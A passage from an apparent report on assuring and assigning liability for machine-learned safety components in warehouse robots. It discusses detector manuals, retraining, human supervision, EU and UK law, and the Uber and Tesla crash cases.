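A detector's manual still needs everything in a scanner's manual, including versions, response times, hardware failures and known faults. It also needs information about the data and the limits of what the network has learned:

| Addition | Example for the detector |
|---|---|
| Tested operating domain | Adults who stand, walk, kneel or reach, in at least 100 lux; no tests with children or wheelchair users |
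| Data | Sites, dates, cameras and number of separate encounters, with the labelling rules |
| Measured performance | Miss rates for each posture and group, with the number of independent tests |
| Known triggering conditions | Low sun through a loading door; dark clothes against a dark floor |
| Threshold | Permitted range, with misses and needless stops at each setting |
| Camera and computer | Exact lens, resolution, image compression and processor used in the tests |
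| Site test | Which people and postures to stage, how often, and what result means rejection |
| Changes that end the claim | New uniforms, lighting, racks, camera position or network version |
| Updates | How the developer tests a new network, how much notice it gives, and when support ends |

The manual should state the number of independent tests behind each result, because "no misses among kneeling people" could describe 30,000 varied encounters or ten pictures of one volunteer. It should also distinguish conditions where the detector performs badly from those nobody has tested, because the integrator needs a restriction in the first case but might decide to run its own tests in the second.

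A longer manual also lets the developer pass on more duties. A line such as "the user must ensure that all persons are detectable" would make the operator responsible for something it can't check. An assumption of use is reasonable only if the integrator or operator can check whether it is true and can make it true.

### General-purpose models as parts

An integrator could use a general-purpose model, which its supplier has trained for a wide range of tasks, instead of the specialised detector. The robot could send the model a picture and ask whether anyone is in the way. The integrator might get a convincing demonstration working in an afternoon, but would have no safety manual for this use.

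The supplier's terms may prohibit using its model in a safety-critical system. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.1, which it released for download in 2024, prohibited use in operating heavy machinery or transport technology. Terms vary between suppliers and versions, so an integrator has to read those for the exact model it plans to use. Permission also isn't evidence that the model is safe for that use, since the supplier may not know how often it fails to detect a person kneeling in a dim aisle.

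IEC allows an integrator to produce missing evidence itself. For this model, that would mean at least the following work:

- defining the operating domain and measuring the miss rate for each group of people;
- finding out how the answer changes with the wording of the question, the picture quality and the order of earlier questions;
- measuring the longest response time, since an average is no use for a stop;
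- making the robot stop if the connection fails or the answer makes no sense;
- keeping the tested version and preventing the supplier from replacing it.

The response time alone could rule the model out. If the model takes one second to respond instead of the detector's 200 milliseconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 1.2 metres before it brakes, and the zone has to grow from about 1.7 to 2.9 metres.

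The integrator can store a downloaded model and keep using the same version. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may change or retire it, and the integrator's test results then apply to a version that is no longer available. In either case, the integrator can't inspect the training data unless the supplier publishes them.

A firm that fine-tunes the model for warehouses takes on the developer's duties for the fine-tuned version, because the training changes how the model behaves. The firm can pass on the original supplier's disclosures, but it needs to run its own tests and write its own manual.

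For now, it is sensible to keep such a model out of the safety function. It could read labels or suggest routes while the laser scanner stops the robot and the safety controller limits its speed. The integrator then has to show only that no output from the model can interfere with the scanner or the speed limit.

### Retraining as a modification

*The Future Of Physical AI Will Be Built On Trust* (Bouvier, 2026) points out that software updates can change how products with AI behave, which makes their safety harder to validate. Updates to conventional software can also change its behavior, but traceability lets engineers justify repeating only some of the tests.

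After a developer retrains a network, an impact analysis can't safely exclude any part of the operating domain, however few pictures they added. The network uses the same internal numbers to recognise everybody, so adding pictures of kneeling pickers can make it worse at recognising people who carry boxes.

A better average can hide this damage. Suppose the old network misses 40 of 100,000 stored encounters and the new one misses 30. The new network might have corrected 22 of the old misses and introduced 12 new ones. If most of the 12 involve people with boxes, the update has created a new hazard in the warehouse. The developer should therefore compare the two versions encounter by encounter and investigate every encounter in which only the new version misses a person.

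The next step could be a trial in which the new network receives pictures from the working robots but doesn't control them. A hundred robots would give it about 150,000 encounters in a month. If it missed nobody, that would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 50,000. This is far from the target of 1 in 18 million, but the trial would be enough to catch many bad updates.

#### Approving changes in advance

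Repeating the whole approval process for every retraining would be slow, and the delay can leave a component with a known weakness in service. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can avoid this repetition by approving a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, a power Congress gave it in 2022. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for devices with AI in December 2024.

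The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts it, the maker doesn't have to apply again before releasing an update that follows the plan. The device must keep the same intended use. For example, the maker could use the plan to retrain a scan-reading program with images from another type of scanner, but not to turn the program into a test for a different disease.

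The robot's developer and integrator could agree on a similar plan. It might allow retraining with more pictures from the same kind of camera, as long as the threshold stays the same and no group's miss rate rises. A new camera or a higher speed would still need a full analysis. IEC's ordinary rules for modifications would still apply, but the firms would have settled much of the analysis and testing beforehand.

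Several acceptable changes can add up to an unacceptable one. If a plan lets each version's miss rate be up to 5% higher than the last version's, ten updates could raise the miss rate by 63%. The developer should compare every new version with both the previous version and the one the integrator originally approved.

#### Keeping the safety case current

In a continuous safety case, the firms keep checking the claims against data collected while the system is in service. For instance, if the case assumes at least 100 lux of light, a sensor can measure the light level and the robot can slow down when a lamp fails.

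*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a version of this for autonomous robots. It uses the tested system as a baseline and separately measures changes in the model, its capabilities, its performance in operation and its surroundings. If the model or its performance gets worse, the robot loses permission to do some tasks. If the warehouse has changed, the robot needs new certification or a revised operating domain, because the old tests no longer match the conditions there. Any confirmed failure that leads to recertification becomes a compulsory test.

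This distinction between a changed robot and a changed warehouse is useful, because restricting the robot may not be enough if the evidence for the remaining tasks is also out of date. But the proposal is a company's draft, and Eide and Holt accept that nobody can calculate the distance from the baseline as one number. Somebody therefore still has to make the hardest judgement, which is what to measure and how much change is too much.

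Waymo's recalls illustrate the duty after release. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026) that one of the two had no fix yet. When a developer knows about a hazard but can't correct it, somebody has to decide whether to restrict the product in the meantime. Waymo had also paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after the construction-closure incident. It develops the driving software and runs the service, so it could decide on the pause and carry it out itself. The robot's developer, integrator and operator would have to agree first, unless their contract gave one of them the power to act.

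### What a human supervisor needs

A firm may add a human supervisor when a detector isn't dependable enough. For example, a supervisor in a control room might watch video from ten robots and be able to stop any of them. The integrator should lower the risk estimate for this supervision only if the supervisor has enough time, information and authority, and a manageable workload.

The supervisor can't react fast enough to prevent many collisions. If it takes two seconds to notice a person and press the button, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 metres before braking and another 1.1 metres while it brakes. The supervisor therefore can't stop it in time if a picker steps out two metres ahead.

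The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the detector. A screen that puts boxes around detected people may draw attention away from a person the detector missed. Live video is better, but a supervisor who sees the same dark picture as the detector may miss the same picker.

A supervisor who has a stop button also needs the freedom to use it. If their manager complains about every needless stop, the supervisor will hesitate, and the two-second estimate will be too low.

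Workload includes having too little to do. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for double jumps, which came every two or three minutes on average. The watchers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. If the robots' detector misses 1 person in 600,000, ten busy robots will miss somebody about once every three years, and nobody can stay ready for that through hundreds of uneventful shifts.

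Even a supervisor who did as well as Mackworth's watchers in their second half-hour would reduce the risk by a factor of only about 4. The usual factor of 10 for responding to an alarm doesn't apply, because a supervisor watching for a silent detector's mistakes has no alarm to prompt them to look. Such a supervisor should be credited with much less risk reduction, and for the robot it is safest to assume none.

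A person can help more if the robot stops first. When the detector's confidence is low, the robot can wait while the supervisor decides whether the way is clear. A slow answer then delays the robot instead of hurting somebody. But if ten robots each stop for a decision 20 times a day, the supervisor gives 200 answers, almost all of them "go", and may stop looking carefully. The integrator should test this by occasionally showing the supervisor recorded scenes with a person in them and counting the wrong answers.

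### Mapping roles and finding liability sinks

Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a person who takes the blame for an AI system's output without having created it or perhaps even understood it. The robot's supervisor could easily become one. Video of a collision would show a picker in plain view and a supervisor who didn't press the button, but not the missing training pictures or the manager who assigned ten robots to one person.

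Ryan and colleagues propose finding such problems before an accident by drawing a map of everyone's responsibilities. The method goes as follows:

1. List the people, organisations and AI systems involved in operation and development.
2. List what each does or decides, and what each produces, such as a data set or a warning.
3. Draw lines to show who is responsible for each task, who uses each product and who has power over whom.
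4. Go through the map with a set of guidewords and ask how each task could go wrong.
5. Add tasks that would prevent the problem or limit the harm, and give each one to somebody.

The guidewords work much like those in a hazard and operability study, but they apply to people's work as well as to equipment. For the robot, they might prompt these questions:

| Guideword | Question |
|---|---|
| Insufficient | Do the training pictures include the night shift? |
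| Misassigned | Is a labelling contractor deciding which body parts matter? |
| Overloaded | Can one person watch ten robots and answer the phone? |
| Duplicated or in conflict | Can the developer and integrator both change the threshold? |
| Missing | Who would tell the developer about new uniforms? |
| Early, late or out of order | Can a new network reach the robots before the integrator tests it? |
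| Incorrect | Does the stated miss rate come from a different camera? |

Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona and on a medical program they were developing. The program reads the records of a patient with type 2 diabetes and predicts whether the risk of a complication, such as a heart attack in the next six months, is high or low. A doctor uses the prediction as a second opinion.

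The map showed that somebody needed to check the software tools used to build the program. Many firms had written these tools, and they might not be suitable for safety-critical work. The map also showed that gaps in the patient database could lead to a wrong treatment. The developer could improve how it selected and processed the data, but it couldn't remove every gap because some groups of patients had too few records.

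Much of the remaining protection then fell to the doctor. Of the seven problems in Ryan and colleagues' published analysis, five had remedies that relied at least partly on the doctor, such as talking to the patient, using the program's explanations or giving priority to clinical experience. The explanations might not help, because the same factors could have similar influence on a high-risk and a low-risk prediction. The extra checks could also lengthen consultations, so a program meant to support doctors might increase their burden. A doctor who followed a wrong prediction could still get the blame.

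Kroll and colleagues see the same tendency across the AI industry. They criticise methods that shift the job of noticing risks to operators and users, for example by giving them explanations of a model's output or asking them to monitor it. Such methods can still be useful, but not as a substitute for fixing problems the developer could fix.

The mapping method has had little testing. Experts have reviewed it, and the team applied it to its own medical program, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents accidents. It also has no firm criteria for deciding who would deserve blame. It is convincing enough for a more modest use, which is finding remedies that rely too heavily on one person. If the map shows that five of seven remedies depend on the same busy person, the developer should look for alternatives.

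### What European law assigns

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the firms behind an AI system more directly than any other law. Under the Act, the "provider" (roughly the developer or integrator) puts the system on the market, and the "deployer" (roughly the operator) uses it. The Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these rules and moved machinery to a separate regulatory track.

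| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses on a separate list, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

#### Duties along the supply chain

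Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that under the AI Act, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it rebrands a system, substantially modifies it or gives it a new high-risk use. A hospital could take on these duties by turning a general health chatbot into a diagnostic tool.

Under the amended law, the original provider must then help the new provider by supplying enough technical documents to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. This is close to what a safety manual provides. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so the new provider may get no documents because of one sentence in the terms.

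A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the firms that supply its AI models, tools, services or components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. Firms that release tools or components under an open licence are exempt, unless they are releasing general-purpose models. The list doesn't include data, although a labelling contractor would presumably count as supplying a service. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines.

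The transition rules could discourage improvements. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a product before the new rules start can keep selling identical units without meeting those rules. A significant design change ends this exemption, so if retraining counts as one, the maker of a medical program has a reason not to fix a known weakness.

#### Why the robot is different

Most of these duties won't apply to the robot. The European Union moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly, and told the European Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, expects that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

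The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, records, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list doesn't include the articles on cooperation along the supply chain and deployers' duties. Under the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use and inform the provider. This makes the deployer of a medical program legally responsible for deciding to withdraw it from use. A warehouse company would instead have to rely on general workplace safety law and its contracts.

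The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), already requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how that behaviour is meant to develop, and the machine must not act outside its defined task and space.

It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a detector that stops learning before it enters service. A fixed network doesn't literally evolve, so a developer could argue that it doesn't need the outside assessment. That would be odd, because a fixed detector that misses a person is just as dangerous. An integrator that wants an independent judgement should require one in the contract.

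Some record-keeping rules will help with updates. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, an article in the Spanish trade press, explains that new machines must identify the software they need to work safely and record every intervention in it, authorised or not. An investigator should then be able to tell whether somebody replaced the robot's network before a collision.

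Trade unionists think the arrangement leaves workers exposed until 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a warehouse worker. Nobody can find out whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record. Ståhl and Romani argue that responsibility should stay with the firms that design, make and deploy such systems.

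The Machinery Regulation partly answers them, because it requires manufacturers to enable a record of a safety system's decisions that is kept for a year. But the record is meant to let authorities check compliance, so the regulation gives the driver or a safety representative no clear right to see it. Ståhl and Romani also have a point about the interim rules. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act, but only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). That standard covers quality management and doesn't specify how often a detector may miss a person.

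These changes don't apply in Great Britain, although the machinery amendments do apply in Northern Ireland, according to papers published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. Wherever the robot works, its integrator can copy the missing duties into its contracts. It can require the developer to disclose known weaknesses, give access for testing, and demand the same from its suppliers. It can also require the warehouse company to stop the robots when the company has reason to think they are dangerous.

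## Deciding who answers when a learned component causes harm

A robot can hit a picker even when a contract assigns every duty and every firm has done its work. Suppose that, before the camera robot broke the leg of a picker kneeling behind a half-open carton, the developer had tested the detector as well as anyone could and disclosed its limits, the integrator had checked the site, and the operator had kept the lens clean. Deciding who was to blame would not settle who must pay for the picker's months off work, because the law sometimes makes a firm pay even when it did nothing wrong.

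### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody can fairly answer for some of the harm that learning machines cause. In outline, the argument is:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine can neither predict nor control some of the particular things it does.
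3. So nobody is responsible when one of those things causes harm.

The conclusion also depends on the machine not being responsible itself, which few people in the debate dispute.

For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, which transfers control from the maker to the operator. The maker of a candle is responsible if it explodes, but the owner is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to the house.

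No manual can do this for a machine that changes its own behaviour. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift learns from the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which costs the company a lot of money. The maker can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since installation. Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. He also thinks that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't help, since any one of them could still make an error.

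### How much of the gap survives

Much of this argument is about machines that keep learning in service, but the robot's detector stopped learning before it was sold. The network that missed the picker is therefore the one the developer tested. The developer still can't look inside the network and find a rule for recognising people, but it can measure how often the network misses them.

Such measurements matter more than Matthias allows. Nobody can predict which relay will weld shut, but its maker has to state the failure rate honestly and the integrator has to design for it. If both do this and a relay still fails, there may be nobody to blame. Engineers have always accepted that such accidents happen, and Matthias acknowledges that society sometimes shares the losses.

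Selling a machine whose behaviour nobody can fully predict is also a choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a lift maker might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, turns the point into a dilemma. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks. She can't control it after that, but if it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame. Anyone who thinks the vehicle's autonomy excuses her would have to excuse recklessness and malice too, while anyone who agrees that it doesn't has to say what conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one.

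The best candidate for a careless act in the robot case is releasing software without knowing how it will respond to a foreseeable input. That would be careless for a scanner, whose developer could find out by reading the code, but no developer can fully predict how a learned detector will respond. But somebody still decided to let the detector control the robot's stop when the integrator could have kept the laser scanner, and that decision needs a justification.

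Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, formalize a related idea. They count an agent as responsible for a harm if it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Suppose two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river, and factory A decides whether to dump its pollutant before factory B does. If A dumps, B can no longer save the fish. A couldn't have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped its own pollutant, so neither factory is responsible for their deaths. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible if the fish died. A is therefore responsible for the gap in responsibility. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility.

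There is a proof that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some level up to *n*. A firm that drafts a contract and leaves nobody to watch for new uniforms is in a similar position to factory A. The proof covers only control, so it doesn't answer the part of Matthias's argument about knowledge.

An organisation may be responsible for an accident that no employee could have foreseen alone. One of the developer's engineers may know that no training picture includes a carton, while a salesperson knows that the customer's aisles are full of them. Neither knows enough to foresee the accident, but their employer had a duty to bring the two facts together. Porter and colleagues accept that an institution can be morally responsible, although they trace that responsibility back to the people in it. If none of those people could have discovered the danger, blaming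 the firm instead doesn't resolve who is responsible.

Others deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new technology. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In their view, the real problem is that a machine may pose more risk than is morally acceptable.

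In *Artificial agents* (2024), Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this problem a control gap, meaning that an agent has less control over events than it morally should. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposed replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. The control gap is the most useful idea in this debate for safety standards because it directs attention to setting a tolerable level of risk and showing that the machine stays within it.

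The remaining case is harm that occurs although everyone took care and the risk was acceptable. Königs thinks such responsibility gaps need not trouble us much. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. The dispute is partly about words. Königs also distinguishes deserving blame from having a moral duty to compensate, and that distinction matters more to the picker. The lack of anyone to blame is tolerable if somebody pays for the broken leg and the developer learns from the saved pictures, but not if nobody pays.

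### From incomplete specifications to unpaid victims

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) connects the philosophical problem with engineering and law. It describes a "semantic gap" between what people want a system to do and what its specification states, a responsibility gap, and a "liability gap", in which the victim bears the loss. It traces all three to complicated surroundings and systems and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Engineers who can't fully state how a car should behave also can't foresee everything it will do, and an injured person then has trouble proving that it did something wrong.

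To narrow the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues propose that engineers, users and lawyers work through difficult situations during design. The group compares its judgement about each case with its general principles and revises either until they fit, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. For example, it might consider whether a driverless car may cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. The designers can then answer for a decision they made deliberately, instead of one they left to be settled by the training data. This wouldn't help with a situation nobody thought of, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover events after the design stage.

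The liability gap is easiest to see when a machine replaces an employee. If a forklift driver carelessly hits a visitor to the warehouse, the driver's employer is vicariously liable under English law, which means it has to pay even if it chose and trained the driver well. A robot can't commit a civil wrong, so the company can't be vicariously liable for a robot that hits the visitor. The visitor has to prove that the company itself was negligent or claim against a manufacturer.

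Burton and colleagues consider a claim against the manufacturer under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 a poor substitute. The Act doesn't require proof of fault, but it probably covers software only if it comes on a physical medium. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

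An employee is in a somewhat better position than a visitor. Under a 1969 British law, an employer counts as negligent if a defect in its equipment injures a worker and the defect is a supplier's fault. The worker would still have to show that somebody was at fault.

These rules can make the more dangerous option cheaper. Suppose a company pays £100,000 a year in compensation for injuries caused by careless forklift drivers. With robots that injured twice as many people, it might pay no compensation if the victims couldn't prove fault. Burton and colleagues want the law to be neutral between people and machines. They propose a statute that would make the company pay for harm caused by an autonomous system as if the system were an employee, without giving the system any other legal status.

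### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to a Volvo, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

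| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Its classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision, and a built-in one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | It starts to slow the car and sounds an alarm |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour and covered more than 100 metres between first detecting the pedestrian and hitting her. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. But each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

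#### Causes and duties

In Porter and colleagues' method, the analyst first chooses the event to explain, here the fatal collision, and then identifies who or what caused it. The software was one cause, because it predicted the collision too late, and the driver was another, because she was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

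Uber's decisions also helped cause the collision. The company had added the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms, and it relied on the driver during that second. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was in control. In a simulation with 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

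The next step is to identify what each party was supposed to do. The software had a task but no duty, since it can't choose to act otherwise. The driver's duty was to watch the road and take over. Uber had to analyse the risks of the experiment and make sure its drivers were paying attention, but it had no adequate process for either, and it had recently reduced the crew from two people to one. Arizona set few requirements for companies testing such cars on its roads.

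#### Who was punished

| Party | What the investigators found | Legal result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Distracted by her phone | Pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023; three years' probation |
| Uber | Weak risk assessment, supervision of drivers and safety culture | No criminal charge; settled with the family |
| Arizona | Insufficient oversight of test cars | None |

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, they charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Ryan and colleagues regret the civil settlement because it meant no court tested how far a company is liable for a crash of this kind.

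Porter and colleagues hold a person morally responsible for a harm only if the person helped to cause it, had a real choice, and could foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or of the care others can expect. The safety driver meets these conditions. She chose to watch the programme and knew what her job was. Uber's expectation that one person would stay alert for hours reduces her share of the blame but doesn't remove it.

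Uber meets the conditions as well. Ryan and colleagues hold it morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but treat its poor risk analysis only as a cause, because commercial pressure may have left the staff without a free choice. This seems too generous to Uber, because pressure from the managers who run a company can hardly excuse the company, though it can excuse an engineer.

The crash is therefore a weak example of a responsibility gap. Several parties were responsible, but only the person closest to the accident, the "liability sink", was convicted of a crime.

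### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury considered the responsibility of both a driver and a company after a crash in Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. The car ran past a stop sign at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

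Their lawyers claimed that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored their attention poorly and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee was solely to blame and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash.

In August 2025, the jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

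In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal. The appeal would go to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which could reduce the award or order a new trial, so the figures aren't final.

The plaintiffs' main criticisms were about the familiar engineering duties of restricting a system to its operating domain and not relying on a human supervisor without good reason. They did not have to explain why a neural network made a particular mistake. The jury evidently thought that a driver's obvious carelessness didn't cancel those engineering duties.

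The evidence was hard to obtain, however. Tesla said it did not have some of the crash data, but the plaintiffs hired an expert who recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla later said it had made an honest mistake. A family that couldn't afford such an expert might have had a much weaker case.

### European claims that need no proof of fault

Under product liability law, an injured person has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's Directive 2024/2853 rewrites these rules for software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products, so two identical robots could fall under different laws.

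#### Who counts as a manufacturer

Under the directive, software, including AI systems, is now a product, whether the supplier installs it in a machine, offers it as a download or runs it on its own computers. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a firm that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the defects the software causes.

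The picker could claim against both the robot's maker and the developer of a defective detector. Each would be liable for the full amount, and they could then divide the cost between themselves. The detector's developer has a defence if the defect comes from the robot's design or the robot maker's instructions. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the picker can claim against the importer. No firm can exclude its liability to the picker by contract.

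Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a third party, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. It can ask for a reduction if the victim was careless. The Florida verdict, by contrast, required Tesla to pay compensation only for its own share of the fault.

#### Updates and retraining

The 1985 rules let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes that defence if the defect was caused by software, an update or a missing safety update, and the cause was within the manufacturer's control. If the detector's developer sends out a retrained network that no longer recognises people with boxes, it can't defend itself by showing that the original network was sound. Courts also have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

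A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to a specialist that fine-tunes the detector for cold stores without the developer's consent, or to a warehouse company that raises its robots' speed beyond the limit in the manual. Either could defend itself by showing that the defect lay in a part it didn't change.

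#### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The picker might ask for the pictures from the collision, the miss rates for kneeling people and the labelling rules. The court has to limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

It must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after such an order;
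- the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. This provision could matter a great deal for neural networks. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

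#### Whether following standards helps

Complying with IEC 61508 or ISO/IEC TR 5469 is not a defence in itself. A court must consider the relevant safety requirements, and good records can help a developer rebut a presumption. But a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and complying with a standard doesn't conclusively show that it meets that test. The directive protects a manufacturer if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, but this protection doesn't cover compliance with a voluntary standard.

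This makes complying with a standard less useful to the developer than in a negligence case, where compliance is evidence of reasonable care. Even a careful developer may still have to pay. This is deliberate, because the developer can insure against such claims and include the cost in the detector's price, while the picker can do neither.

#### What the directive leaves open

The directive doesn't settle how to judge a product that everyone knows will sometimes fail. The robot's detector might miss 1 person in 18 million, as its specification allows. The developer could say that no detector is perfect and that people are entitled to expect only the agreed rate. The picker could reply that people are entitled to expect a robot not to run into them, and that the agreed rate was a private arrangement between firms. The picker has the better argument if an affordable laser scanner would have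 stopped the robot. If there was no such alternative, it is much less clear who is right.

Manufacturers also keep the defence that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict it. A developer would have trouble persuading a court to accept this defence for the problem with half-open cartons if an hour of staged encounters with cartons would have revealed it.

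The directive also does not make a warehouse company liable if it only operates the robots. If the company ignored near misses or left a bypass on, the picker has to rely on national negligence and workplace injury law. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business either, so the company can't use it to recover the cost of crushed stock.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a firm had breached a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output.

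The picker could have used the proposal against the warehouse company as well as the manufacturers. For example, after proving that the company had ignored an instruction to monitor the robots, the picker might not have had to prove exactly how this led to the missed stop. But the picker would still have had to prove the breach, so the proposal would not have helped the victim of an accident in which everyone took care.

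The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did. Claims against operators therefore depend on national rules, which vary in how much evidence a claimant can demand from the operator.

### Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" before it goes on the road. This entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. A vehicle that travels without anyone ready to take over must also have a licensed operator. The government has aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

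A person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". While the vehicle drives itself, they generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives, though they still have duties such as insuring it. If the vehicle signals them to take over, they become responsible again after a set period. The vehicle therefore has to give them enough time, which would prevent some of the unfairness of holding a person responsible for a machine's last-second mistake.

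The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. If a company's vehicles fall short, the regulator can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. It is an offence to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information from it, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured. Inspectors will also investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame.

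Compensation comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Burton and colleagues treat this as an ad hoc solution because it doesn't extend to other autonomous systems. The arrangement works well for the victim, who doesn't need to know whether a sensor, a network or an update caused the crash.

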